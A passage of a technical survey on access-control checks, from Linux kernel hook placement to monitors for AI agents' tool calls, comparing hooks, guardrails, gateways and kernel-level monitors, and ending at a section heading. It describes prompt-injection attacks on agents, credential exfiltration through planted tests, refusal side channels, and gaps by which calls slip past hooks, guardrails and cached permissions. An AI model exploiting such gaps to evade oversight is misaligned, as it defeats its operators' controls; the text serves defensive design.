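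Identifying what a kernel function does takes human knowledge, because nothing in the code identifies an operation as "removing a directory". The researchers started from a list of 504 operations and spent about a week writing roughly 100 rules that connect code patterns to file and network operations. One rule classifies a function as removing a directory if it sets an inode's size to zero and reduces the inode's link count.

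The researchers compared TAHOE's output with the hooks that SELinux's developers had placed in Linux 2.4.21. For 26 file hooks, which the developers had put in 40 places, TAHOE left out four needed hooks and added an unnecessary hook in 13 places. For 12 socket hooks in 12 places, it left out none and added four unnecessary ones. A missing hook may open a security hole, while an unnecessary one may deny access to people who have permission. The researchers believed that SELinux's placement was free of errors, so any mistake the developers had made would count against TAHOE.

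In *Leveraging "Choice" to Automate Authorization Hook Placement* (2012), Muthukumaran, Jaeger and Ganapathy tried to remove the need for hand-written rules. They studied servers that manage objects for many clients, such as the X server, which manages windows on a shared display. The X server's developers proposed authorization hooks in 2003, deployed them in 2007 and added more later. Muthukumaran and colleagues blame such delays partly on the lack of an agreed definition of a security-sensitive operation.

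They use the client's choices in place of a definition. When a client names a window, it chooses from a collection that the server keeps for all clients, and with its command it chooses what the server does to that window. Both choices need authorization. Similarly, an agent that calls `publish_file` chooses a file and a folder through the two arguments, and chooses the operation through the tool's name.

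The tool follows client input through the program. If the program uses that input to look up an object in a collection, the tool treats the object as sensitive. If the input also determines whether a branch runs, and the branch accesses a sensitive object, the tool places a hook there. It then removes duplicates. For example, when every branch after a decision needs the same check, one hook before the decision replaces the hooks in the branches. On part of the X server, removing duplicates reduced 1,382 possible hooks to 532.

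Developers had placed 201 hooks in the same code. For part of the PostgreSQL database, the tool placed 579 hooks and developers had placed 325. The tool's hooks are often finer than developers wanted. For example, two functions in the X server let a client change any of more than 20 graphics settings. The tool placed a separate hook for each setting, but developers had considered one hook per function enough. Finer hooks allow more precise rules, but someone has to write those rules and maintain the hooks.

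The tool matched all the manual hooks in PostgreSQL and all but seven in the X server. Three of those seven covered requests for every object in a collection, where the client doesn't pick a specific one. Users still have to specify where client requests enter the program and, for PostgreSQL, which functions look up objects. The tool also didn't track whether two pointers lead to the same data, so it could miss some uses of client input.

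### Searching the whole kernel

Linux 4.18.5, released in 2018, has 15.8 million lines of code and about 115,000 indirect calls, which take the function's address from a variable. A call to write a file, for example, leads to a different function for each file system. An analysis that ignores indirect calls misses many paths. One that matches functions only by their parameter types finds about 81,000 possible targets per call.

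*PeX* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) reduced this to an average of six by using the kernel's interfaces, which specify what each function pointer is for. It left 8 per cent of the indirect calls unresolved.

PeX starts with 196 known checks and finds another 88 functions that contain them. It then looks for functions that run only after a check in some part of the kernel and treats them as possibly privileged. It searches for other paths that reach those functions from a system call without the check. This produced 2,088 groups of warnings. The researchers reviewed them by hand and sent 36 reports to kernel developers, who confirmed 14. Two of the 14 concerned redundant checks, which waste time but don't create a vulnerability.

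One confirmed report concerned symbolic links on XFS, a Linux file system. The ordinary system call for reading a link goes through a hook that checks permission, but a special XFS request reached the same inner function without that check. SELinux has separate rules for reading links and making special requests, so a program with permission only for special requests could also read links. The developers disagreed about whether this mattered, because the special request already required an administrator's privilege.

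The developers' responses also show how hard it is to tell from code alone whether calls from inside the system need a check. Four of the reports they confirmed were about missing checks in eCryptfs, but they took no action on eight reports of missing socket hooks in functions that kernel code uses to open its own network connections. PeX can find a path without a check, but someone who knows the system has to decide whether the path needs one.

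Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce warnings on the same kernel. Their tool, ACHyb, uses a more selective static analysis and then runs the kernel with an extra test before each suspicious operation. A fuzzer, a program that generates many varied inputs, makes system calls to try to trigger these tests. ACHyb issued 76 warnings, of which the researchers judged 22 to be real errors, including all 14 they credited to PeX.

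If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each warning, PeX's list takes 522 hours to review, or about 37 hours for each real error. ACHyb's list takes 19 hours, or less than an hour for each real error. But the fuzzer triggered only a little over 30 per cent of the inserted tests, so ACHyb may have discarded real errors that the fuzzer didn't reach. ACHyb's 22 errors also include seven new ones, and kernel developers had confirmed only two of those when the study appeared.

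Tools that search for all kinds of missing checks have found many more errors. *Detecting Missing-Check Bugs via Semantic- and Context-Aware Criticalness and Constraints Inferences* (2019) describes CRIX, which compares how similar pieces of code check the same kind of variable. CRIX led to 278 new bug reports for Linux, each with a patch, and maintainers accepted 151 of the patches. These figures don't show how many access checks were missing, because CRIX also looks for missing checks unrelated to permissions.

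### A check on the wrong name

Even a correctly placed hook can give a wrong answer if the security module fills in its query incorrectly. *TALISMAN* (Capobianco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examines how SELinux, AppArmor and Tomoyo turn a request into a query that names a subject, an object and an operation. Its tool checks whether untrusted data can improperly influence any of the three. On a 2015 version of Linux, the tool verified 80 per cent of the 351 arguments in the modules' queries.

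The tool verified 63 of the 102 SELinux hook functions it analysed, but none in AppArmor or Tomoyo, which identify files by path name. Some Linux file systems can ignore case in chosen directories, but these two modules do not. A rule that denies access to a file may therefore fail to match a request that capitalises its name differently, even though the file system opens the same file. A maintainer of the kernel's file-system layer confirmed the problem. As in Janus, the cause was a security component that interpreted names in its own way.

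### Where the list of sensitive operations comes from

Every tool that tests or chooses where checks go needs a list of sensitive operations. People can supply the list, or the tool can infer it from existing checks or from what clients control. An operation missing from the list can remain unprotected without causing a warning.

| Study | Source of the list | What the tool can miss |
|---|---|---|
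| Zhang and colleagues, 2002 | Accesses to twelve data types chosen by people | Operations that reach sensitive data in other ways |
| Edwards and colleagues, 2002 | Accesses to chosen data types, with the permissions seen in recorded runs | Code that the test programs don't run, and checks missing everywhere |
| Ganapathy and colleagues, 2005 | 504 named operations and about 100 hand-written rules | Operations for which nobody wrote a rule |
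| Muthukumaran and colleagues, 2012 | Objects and operations that a client can choose | Sensitive state that the client doesn't select, such as a global setting |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Functions that run after a known check | Functions that no check protects |
| Hu and colleagues, 2021 | Functions whose calls depend on a known check | Functions that no check protects |

Suppose the document store has a function `share_folder()` that adds readers to a folder, and none of its callers checks access. A tool that compares callers will find no inconsistency. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider such a function unlikely in recent kernels. That assumption is reasonable for code that many people have reviewed for decades, but much less so for a new tool server whose only programmer may have forgotten access checks altogether.

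A tool that traces client input would find `share_folder()` if an agent's request can choose the folder. The nightly job is harder to find because it takes its files from a queue. An employee chose those files earlier, but the tool can connect the job to that choice only if the person using the tool has listed the queue as a place where requests enter the program.

The programmers of a new server can build the distinction between checked and unchecked objects into the code. For example, `place_file()` could accept only an `ApprovedWrite`, a type that only the company's access check can create. If the nightly job tried to pass an ordinary file and folder, the program would not compile. The approved value has to contain the resolved file and folder, because a second lookup by name would bring back the file-lock error. It also has to stay within one program, because if a tool server sends the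 store a network message marked "approved", the mark is unreliable unless the store can verify who made the decision.

A harness usually finds a tool's code by looking up the name in the model's output, so running a tool is also an indirect call. If the harness keeps all its tools in one table, a reviewer has a complete list of the calls that the model can make through the harness. But the table doesn't show what each tool does. A tool called `summarise_folder` may also save its summary in a shared folder. If the tool never calls the policy engine, a proof that the engine decides correctly would not cover that write.

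## Checking tool calls in the harness, the gateway and the tool server

A call to `publish_file` passes through the harness, a gateway and the tool server, and the company can add a check at any of them without changing the operating system. The same rule gives different protection at each. The table compares the three for an employee's request to put the confidential forecast in the Sales folder.

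| | Harness | Gateway | Tool server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information at hand | The conversation, the tool's name and the arguments | The tool's name, the arguments and the caller's credentials | The arguments, the caller's credentials and, from the document store, the file's label and the folder's readers |
| Calls that pass the check | Those that this harness sends through its ordinary tool code | Those from every harness that the company routes through it | Every call to this server, from any client |
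| What can change before the write | What the names refer to, the label and the readers | The same facts, for a shorter time | Very little, if the check and the write share a transaction |
| Who could alter the check | The user, or an agent that can edit the harness's files | The gateway's administrators | Whoever runs the server, possibly another company |

### Hooks in the harness

Claude Code, a coding agent, lets people attach their own programs, called hooks, to certain points in its harness. According to Anthropic, PreToolUse hooks run after the model has written the arguments and before the harness processes the call. In the company's kit for building other agents, a hook receives the tool's name, its arguments and a session identifier, and it can allow the call, block it or change the arguments.

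A PreToolUse hook for `publish_file` would receive the words "forecast" and "Sales". It could compare them with a list of forbidden names, or query the document store for the label and the readers. Querying the store applies the company's actual rule, but the answer may be out of date by the time the store writes the file.

The hook also runs only if its matcher, a pattern that Claude Code compares with the tool's name, matches the tool being called. Otherwise the hook doesn't check the call, even if the company's rule and the program that applies it are correct. Tools on MCP servers have names that begin with `mcp__` and the server's name. Anthropic warns that a matcher containing only this beginning, such as `mcp__memory`, matches no tool, because Claude Code compares it with the whole name. The matcher has to end in `__.*` to cover all the server's tools. If the server comes bundled with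 a plugin, its tools have longer names, and even the corrected matcher misses them.

Some failures also let calls through. A hook can pass the decision to a tool on an MCP server, but if that server is disconnected or returns an error, Claude Code reports the error and proceeds with the call. A filter that selects particular shell commands is only best-effort, so Anthropic recommends the separate permission system for firm prohibitions. A hook may also ask another Claude model to decide, which brings back the risk that someone persuades the model with well-chosen text.

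Administrators can install hooks through managed settings, and users cannot switch these off from their own settings. Other hooks are easier to alter. For instance, Anthropic's example of a hook that blocks destructive commands is a script in the project folder, where a coding agent normally edits files, so the agent could change the script unless another rule protects it.

### Guardrails that run beside the agent

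In the Agents SDK, OpenAI's library for building agents, checks are called guardrails. They run at different times, and each can block only actions that have not yet happened.

| Guardrail | When it runs | What a refusal can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| On the user's input, blocking | Before the agent starts | The whole run |
| On the user's input, parallel | While the agent works | Whatever the agent has not yet done |
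| On a tool's input | Before the tool runs | That call |
| On a tool's output | After the tool runs | The model's use of the result |
| On the final output | After the agent finishes | Delivery of the answer |

In the Python version, guardrails on the user's input run in parallel with the agent by default. If a guardrail takes two seconds to judge the employee's request and the agent's first call reaches the document store after a second and a half, the refusal arrives half a second after the forecast appears in the Sales folder. The refusal stops any further calls and saves the cost of running the model, but people may already be reading the forecast.

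OpenAI recommends blocking execution when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel execution when speed matters more than avoiding "speculative work". Parallel execution is reasonable for an agent that only drafts text, since the program can throw the draft away. Publishing a file can't be fully undone this way, because someone may have read the file before it is deleted.

Even a blocking guardrail on the user's input would miss many attacks on `publish_file`, because it checks the employee's request, which may be harmless, before the agent opens the document containing the injected instruction. A guardrail on the tool's input is better placed because it runs at every call to that tool. OpenAI gives an example that checks the call's arguments for secrets. Such a guardrail can skip the call and return a message, or stop the run with an error.

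Tool guardrails cover functions that developers define with the SDK's `tool()` function. They don't cover handoffs to another agent, tools that OpenAI hosts, or the built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and applying patches. Developers who use these powerful tools need another check, such as an approval, which pauses the run until a person accepts or rejects the call.

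### In a gateway

A gateway can apply one policy to many agents, even if they use different harnesses. MCP doesn't require a gateway, so the company has to route its agents' calls through one and close the direct connections to the tool servers. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a gateway monitor called ARM. It presents the tool servers' tools to the harness as its own, and passes a call on only if none of its four layers of rules refuses it. ARM runs in a separate process from the agent, which makes it harder to tamper with than a script in the agent's own folder. Chinaei concedes that ARM can check every call only if the company sends every call through it, which ARM's code alone cannot guarantee.

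ARM's first layer sets fixed limits. For example, it refuses text arguments of more than 10,000 characters and stops a tool after 100 calls in a session. It also records a fingerprint of each tool's input schema at the first call and refuses later calls if the schema has changed, which guards against a server that replaces a harmless tool after the company has accepted it. A gateway is a good place for such limits because checking them doesn't require knowledge of files or folders.

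Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, divide the work differently. Their software modifies the libraries through which an agent calls its model. It suspends each tool call there and sends the call's details to a gateway for a decision. The gateway decides, but code in the harness enforces the decision, so a program that makes calls outside the modified libraries avoids the check. The gateway processes a call in three stages:

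1. It extracts all text from the arguments, through up to 32 levels of nesting. If there is too much to extract, it treats the call as suspicious.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns for known dangers, such as database commands hidden in a search term.
3. It applies the operator's own policies, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for up to five minutes while a person decides.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks that its developers had collected. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 per cent, all of them database queries containing a legitimate "or". The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. Yuan and colleagues did not measure whether agents still completed their tasks. The perfect score is weak evidence that AEGIS would block new attacks, because they chose both the patterns and the test cases. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample, the true miss rate could be about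 6 per cent, because a system with that rate would still block all 48 roughly 5 per cent of the time (0.94⁴⁸).

Pattern matching would also miss this call, because neither "forecast" nor "Sales" looks dangerous. To stop it, AEGIS would need a separate policy that takes the label and the readers as inputs. General policy languages such as Amazon's Cedar can express this kind of rule. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), Cedar's method of evaluating rules has been formally proved correct, but languages like it mainly base decisions on identities, group memberships and the attributes of resources. The proof doesn't guarantee that those attributes are current, so if the gateway uses an hour-old list of readers, Cedar can apply the rule correctly and still reach the wrong decision.

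### In the tool server

The tool server can apply the rule to the forecast itself. It looks up the file and folder names in the document store, reads the label and the list of readers, and uses the same file and folder for the write. This is ordinary authorization, and it works the same way whether a person, a program or a language model made the request.

The server must also check access for the right subject. It often connects to the document store with its own credentials, so to avoid becoming a confused deputy, it has to check the employee's rights before it acts or pass her identity to the store. A program that writes directly to the store bypasses the server, so `place_file()` inside the store is still the safest place for a rule that must hold for everybody.

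The tool server does not receive the conversation. Suppose the employee is allowed to publish a public price list to the Sales folder. The server receives the same request whether she asked the model to publish the list or a sentence in a supplier's document caused the model to do so. In either case the request satisfies the rule about confidential files, so the server allows it.

The tool server's programmers know what a tool does, while a check in the harness or the gateway has to trust a description. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) tested this in *Agenra* with a tool that deletes several objects at once. When they registered the tool with fewer effects than it had, their monitor allowed a call that also deleted an undeclared object.

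This advantage disappears if someone the company doesn't trust runs the server. Chinaei ranks tool descriptions lowest of five levels of trust, below even the results of untrusted tools, because a malicious server can rewrite them to influence the model. The company can't rely on such a server to apply the company's rule, so it has to check the call before it leaves the gateway.

### Tracing what led to a call

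Research monitors are meant to supply information that the tool server lacks about how a call came about. Papers on these monitors often compare them with two designs from 2025, Progent and CaMeL. Progent applies rules to each call's tool and arguments. It could, for instance, restrict `publish_file` to the Sales folder, but Palumbo and colleagues class it as a system that does not track what caused a call.

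CaMeL changes the agent itself. As Chinaei describes it, CaMeL takes the plan from the user's request and prevents later text from changing it. A sentence in a supplier's document therefore could not add a `publish_file` call. CaMeL also attaches capabilities to data, which limit where the data may go. Developers have to build the agent around this separation of planning and execution, which suits tasks whose steps are clear from the start better than tasks where the agent must read something before it can decide what to do.

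FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, works with an ordinary agent. It uses rules in Datalog, a language that originated in database research, and handles a call as follows:

1. Code in the harness records each message, tool call and result, together with the earlier events that may have influenced it. Everything in the model's input counts as a possible influence on what the model writes next.
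2. When the agent attempts a sensitive action, the harness suspends it.
3. The monitor gathers facts about the action, the authenticated user and every event that may have influenced the action. It waits until its own copy of the record includes all these events.
4. A Datalog engine works out everything that follows from the facts and the rules.
5. If the result includes a denial, the harness blocks the action. Otherwise it needs an explicit permission or, failing that, a default that the operator has chosen.

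Three of the rules in their main example are:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event, however long the chain. `HasSecret` spreads from sensitive files in the same way. Suppose the agent reads a supplier's web page and the forecast, then tries to publish to a folder that partners can read. The call depends on both the page and the forecast, so the last rule blocks it. If the agent had read only the forecast, this rule would allow the call. To block it, the company would need a stricter rule without the `Tainted` condition.

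Datalog suits a check that runs before every operation, because the calculation always ends and gives one result when the set of facts is finite. The facts may still be wrong or out of date. Palumbo and colleagues also let a language model translate written policies into Datalog, but they warn that the model may omit or misstate a condition, so someone has to validate the rules.

The tests of FORGE used AgentDojo, a set of tasks in banking, travel and office work in which some tool results contain hostile instructions. The agent used GPT-4o, and each configuration went through the full set of 97 harmless and 949 attacked runs five times. In the four configurations below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

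| Added protection | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model chooses which tools the request needs | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with an information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with a provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The information-flow policy, which comes from an earlier system called FIDES, blocks any consequential call once the model's input contains untrusted text. Most useful tasks involve reading such text, so the agent failed two thirds of them. The provenance policy instead checks each argument. It allows a call if the user requested its effect and the destination comes from an acceptable source, even if the agent has read untrusted text.

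Even so, the agent completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks with the provenance policy than without added protection. The tool filter in the second row is a strong alternative. The rate of successful attacks was 2.2 percentage points lower with the provenance policy than with the filter, but the rate of harmless tasks completed was also 10.9 points lower. But the filter doesn't examine arguments, so it cannot protect `publish_file` in a task that needs that tool. The results come from one older model and one type of attack, and an attacker who knew the policy might do better.

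On another benchmark, with 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond. Refusals add more time, because the agent then has to find another way to do its task. On AgentDojo, the provenance policy raised the mean length of a run from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds, about 30 per cent, but raised the median by only about 6 per cent, so a minority of runs became much longer.

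A monitor can also help an agent complete its task. Palumbo and colleagues turned airline and retail business rules into Datalog and tested three newer models on τ²-Bench, a customer service benchmark. With the monitor, the average success rate rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on retail tasks. The agents were not under attack, but they sometimes broke a rule by mistake, and a refusal with an explanation gave them a chance to correct it. One of the three models did slightly worse on the airline tasks.

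### Permissions that a call uses up

Some rules depend on how often an agent has already acted. The company might let an agent publish once to the Marketing folder and once to the Sales folder during a task. Agenra, the monitor by Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, keeps an ordered list of such permissions. For each call, it picks the first matching permission that has uses left and deducts one use before the tool runs. If the tool fails, Agenra does not restore the use, because the tool may have done part of its work.

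Under this method, widening a permission can block a legitimate task. Suppose the list has one permission to publish to the Marketing folder, then one for the Sales folder, and an agent publishes to Sales and then to Marketing. Both calls succeed. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either folder. The Sales call now uses up the wider permission, which comes first in the list, so the Marketing call fails. An agent can also now publish to Sales twice, which was previously forbidden.

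Choosing permissions more cleverly would not solve this in general. Suppose one permission covers folders A and B, another covers A and C, and the agent first publishes to A. The monitor has to choose which permission to use before the next call arrives. If it uses the first, a later call for B fails, and if it uses the second, a later call for C fails. Barth and Mitchell proved a result of this kind for digital licences in 2006.

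Agenra therefore checks changes to a policy before they take effect. It tries to prove that every sequence of calls that worked under the old permissions still works under the new ones. In a test with 51 changes that the researchers wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that preserved the existing tasks and none of the 30 that broke one. Such a proof does not show that a change is safe. For example, raising the limit on sending a report preserves every old task but also lets the agent send a second copy.

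The core, which decides on calls, is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs about programs. The proofs cover the Lean functions that run in the finished monitor, but not the Python code that translates policies, passes calls to the core and starts the tools. Other Python code running in the same process could interfere with this code. The core is a small component of the kind Anderson wanted, but the check as a whole depends on software without a proof.

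Agenra adds little delay. Tasks of three to five calls took a median of 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds on local test tools, after about 22 milliseconds of setup per task. In trials with language models, under 20 fixed attacks, an unprotected Qwen model sent a private report 15 times and an unprotected Hermes model did so once. Agenra reduced both figures to zero, but so did a simple hand-written guard. Under attack, Qwen completed 5 of 20 tasks and Hermes 10 of 20, with or without protection. The trials support having a check, but they don't show that a verified check stops more attacks than a hand-written one.

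They also exposed a gap in the policy, which at the time required outgoing text to be public but did not require it to come from the program that prepares reports for release. The models proposed five calls with public text from elsewhere. The policy would have allowed all five, but the hand-written guard refused them. A proof that a monitor follows its policy cannot reveal that the policy is missing a rule. The researchers then added a rule about the text's origin.

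### What a refusal reveals

A refusal prevents an operation but also gives the agent information. If the document store returns "you may not read this file" for one name and "no such file" for another, the agent learns which files exist. Chinaei uses the term "causality laundering" for a leak in which an injected instruction makes the agent attempt something forbidden, and a later, permitted message contains what the agent learned from the refusal. Monitors that track only the data in successful results do not flag the message, because it contains nothing from the protected file.

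One refusal reveals little, but the answers to many attempts can together reveal much more. If each attempt can have *k* outcomes, *n* attempts can distinguish up to *k*ⁿ situations. With three outcomes (permitted, forbidden and not found), ten attempts can distinguish up to 59,049. Limiting the number of refusals per task therefore reduces how much can leak, as does giving the same answer for forbidden and missing files.

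ARM is stricter. It records each refused call, marks the next call as possibly influenced by it, and refuses that call too. Chinaei tested this on one hand-built scenario, and tested ARM on two others about different leaks. ARM stopped all three leaks, while a simpler monitor stopped none, and each ARM decision took less than a millisecond. He did not run the scenarios with live models or measure how many harmless calls ARM refuses.

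That number could be high. In another test by Palumbo and colleagues, agents that study the side effects of drugs needed a supervisor's approval before they could query a government database. FORGE refused 40 queries in 15 runs. After a refusal, the agent requested approval and tried again, and all 15 runs ended with the correct answer. ARM's rule would have refused the request for approval because it directly followed a refusal. Taken literally, the rule would also refuse the next call, since each new refusal marks the call after it. Yet the rule can miss an agent that waits a few calls before passing on what it has learned.

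The company can treat the useful refusals in that test, which concerned the agent's own procedure, differently from harmful ones, which concern protected objects. Its check could explain that the agent needs approval to publish, but give only a general refusal when the reason is the forecast's label or the folder's readers, and record the full reason in a log for staff. This matters most in the tool server, which has the most information about the object. A harness that refuses based on the two names alone can't reveal the label because it doesn't have it.

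### One checkpoint or several

Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the whole monitor favours a single checkpoint, because one program with one policy is easier to examine than three. Separate policies also become inconsistent over time. If someone updates the definition of staff in the document store but not in the gateway, employees will receive refusals that neither policy explains by itself. Additional checks also increase the number of mistaken refusals. If three checks each independently refuse 1.2 per cent of harmless calls, together they refuse about 3.6 per cent.

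However, no single place on the path has all the facts. For example, the harness has the conversation, while the document store has the current list of readers. A second check can also block forbidden calls that the first one misses. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of forbidden calls for unrelated reasons, only 1 per cent will get past both. But if the gateway and the tool server use the same outdated copy of the folder's reader list, they will miss the same calls and the second check adds nothing. ARM's four layers have a similar weakness, because a call that bypasses the proxy avoids all four.

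It is better to use several checkpoints but enforce each rule at only one of them, where the facts it needs are available. The document store would apply the rule about confidential files and outside readers, in the same transaction as the write. The gateway would limit which tools each agent may use and how often. The harness would check whether the employee requested the publication and what the agent had read beforehand. An attack that gets past the harness can then publish a price list that nobody requested, but not the forecast to outsiders.

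Each checkpoint should only be able to refuse a call, not overrule another checkpoint's refusal, as is mostly the case for Linux security modules. Changes to arguments need particular care because Anthropic runs all the hooks that match a call in parallel, so one hook may not correct a folder's name before another checks it. Whatever the hooks decide, a later check has to examine the arguments that the tool will actually receive.

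## Checking system calls and network traffic below the tools

A call to `publish_file` names one action and two objects, so it can be checked before it runs. Most coding agents also have a shell tool, which takes a single string such as `pytest` and runs it as a command. The resulting program can make any system call that the user's rights permit. The tool call is the declared action, and the actual actions are the system calls and network requests that follow, of which there can be many. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) monitored a coding agent whose tool calls led to an average of 28,167 access decisions per task.

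### A permitted call that also reads a credential file

The company's programmers use a coding agent to maintain the document store, and the harness allows any call that runs the tests. A call could go as follows.

1. The model requests the shell command `pytest`, which starts a common test program for Python.
2. The harness compares the string with its rules and allows it.
3. The test program opens its libraries, finds the test files in the project and runs them.
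4. One test, which arrived with an outside contribution, opens the file that holds the programmer's cloud credentials. The programmer may read this file, so the kernel's ordinary check passes.
5. The same test sends the contents to an outside server.
6. The harness returns the result to the model: all tests passed.

The harness applied its rule correctly, and nobody had to persuade the model of anything. A stricter rule about the command string would not help, because the string is the same whether or not the tests are harmless. Reading the test files beforehand would help only if the reader could predict everything the tests would do, including what they load while running.

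In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared tool-level checks with a monitor in the kernel. They took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects and generated 190 recordings of agent work, 114 of which broke a rule. Some broke it directly in a tool call, others in a script the agent had written earlier, and others in a file that looked harmless from outside. Three kinds of tool-level check (a language model, text patterns and information-flow tracking) caught direct violations about as well as the kernel monitor, but caught almost none of those hidden in scripts or files. Overall, the tool-level checks detected 34 to 40 per cent of the violations, and the kernel monitor detected 77 per cent.

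### How AgentBouncer decides

AgentBouncer checks the actual actions of agents that write software. Its procedure has these steps:

1. Before a tool runs, the harness sends AgentBouncer the tool call, the tool's description and the reason that the model gave for the call.
2. The tool runs in a container. When a program there makes a system call that concerns files, the network or other programs, a seccomp filter makes the kernel hold the call and pass it to AgentBouncer, which runs outside the container.
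3. AgentBouncer reduces the call to an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write.
4. It looks for the same request in the exact cache, which holds the decisions that a language model has already made during this task.
5. If it finds none, it consults the preseeded profile, a fixed list of 60 permissions that most tasks need, such as running system programs and reading shared libraries.
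6. If the profile doesn't cover the request, AgentBouncer looks for an earlier permission that the model extended to a parent directory.
7. Only then does it query the model, called the arbiter. The arbiter judges whether the request is necessary for the user's task and the current tool call, and whether it is safe. It should refuse anything unsafe, however necessary, and allow anything clearly safe. In between, the less obvious the need, the more certain it has to be that the request is safe.
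8. AgentBouncer stores the answer. With a permission, the arbiter may also promote it to a parent directory, which allows the same kind of access to everything below.
9. The kernel carries out a permitted call. Otherwise the program receives a permission error, and the harness later explains the refusal to the agent.

A system call that opens a network connection contains only an address and a port, and encryption usually hides the data sent over the connection. AgentBouncer therefore blocks direct outside connections and forces traffic through a proxy. The proxy decrypts web requests and submits the address and contents of each one to the same procedure.

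The credential file is not in the profile, so the arbiter would decide whether the test could read it. Its instructions are to refuse access to credentials unless the task explicitly requires them. The test would get an error, and the remaining tests could still run. If the arbiter allowed the read, the proxy could still stop the leak. In one of Joos and Pradel's attacks, the arbiter usually allowed a program to read a system configuration file but refused every request to send the contents to an unrelated server.

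### Attacks, tasks and delay

Joos and Pradel combined 85 attack goals with real programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software issues with tests for the solutions. They delivered each goal to the agent by four routes, for a total of 340 attacks: text in the task description, a malicious tool, a planted script with an instruction to run it, and code that ran with the project's tests. The agent and most of the model-based defences ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

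| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Harmless tool calls that failed because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | – |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules for tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| Drift: a model compares tool calls with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard: a model judges each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| AgentSentinel: a model reviews system events afterwards | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
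| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.3% |
| AgentBouncer without its arbiter | 0.0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |

Llama Guard stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only by refusing most of the agent's work. AgentSentinel also monitors the actual actions, but it kills the process only after they have happened, and in 24 attacks the full damage was already done. The small differences in completed tasks between AgentBouncer, AgentSentinel and no protection may be due to chance, since there were only 85 tasks.

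Most of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer involved steps that are not clearly harmful on their own, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. The test used one agent and fixed attack commands, so an attacker who adapts to the arbiter might do better.

When there was no attack, the average task took 108 seconds with AgentBouncer and 60 without it, and model costs rose by 38 per cent. AgentSentinel increased the time by 356 per cent. AgentBouncer is faster because the arbiter made only 7.8 of the 28,167 decisions in an average task. The profile made 96.7 per cent of them, and the two caches made the rest. If the arbiter had made every decision, a task would have taken about 25 hours of model time and cost 13 dollars.

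### What a remembered permission leaves open

The caches save this time by lengthening the gap between check and use. For a stored permission, the gap lasts until the task ends, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted such designs. At one relevant change an hour, the earlier formula gives a 3 per cent chance of a change within 108 seconds. The real rate is probably much higher, because the agent spends the task changing files.

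Joos and Pradel give the example of an attacker who overwrites a script after the arbiter has allowed it to run, so that the cache lets the changed script start. They argue that the script still needs further system calls to do harm, and that AgentBouncer checks those as well. These checks defend well against a deletion or connection that nobody has requested before, but are weaker when the harmful request matches one that the cache or the profile already allows.

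The cached permission also leaves out which tool was running, although the arbiter considers this when it makes a decision. The cache stores only the operation, the resource and the type of access. If the arbiter lets the test program read a file because the tests need it, every later tool in the same task can read it too.

A promoted permission also covers objects the arbiter never evaluated, including files that don't exist yet. In one run, the arbiter allowed a harmless command to read a file about the processor and promoted the permission to all of `/sys`, where Linux keeps information about devices and the kernel. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting there, and AgentBouncer did not consult the arbiter. The caches caused two of the 36 successful attacks. Promotions end with the task, and a stored refusal takes precedence over them, which limits the damage. *Kairos* (2026) makes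 enforcement at the same boundary transactional.

### A language model inside the check

The arbiter takes 3.3 seconds on average to answer, so it could not run in a kernel hook while the kernel holds a shared lock. It has to run at the system-call entry, where it is subject to the pitfalls Garfinkel found. Its slow answers also leave more time for a name to be redirected to something else.

Outside text can also influence the arbiter. AgentBouncer withholds tool results from the arbiter, but it still reads the user's task, the tool call and the agent's reason for the call. Attacks that put text into the task succeeded 14.1 per cent of the time, against 7.1 per cent for the other two routes, mostly in cases that were not clearly harmful. The arbiter therefore fails Anderson's requirements for the same reasons as a model's own refusal, though an attacker has fewer opportunities to get text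 to it.

A check that relies on a model's judgement may also make different decisions when the model changes. Zheng and colleagues repeated their test with a second model and compared the results using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.59 for the check that relied on a model's judgement and between 0.85 and 0.92 for three checks with fixed rules.

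Joos and Pradel accept these drawbacks because the fixed profile alone stopped every attack but left the agent hardly able to work, as the table shows. The arbiter grants exceptions to the profile, which would otherwise refuse everything not on its list. For objects that no task should touch, such as the credential file, the operator can add refusals to the profile, and the arbiter never decides on those. Joos and Pradel left such refusals out of their tests to avoid fitting the profile to the attacks, so a company that knows which of its files are sensitive could improve on their result.

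### The sandboxes in current coding agents

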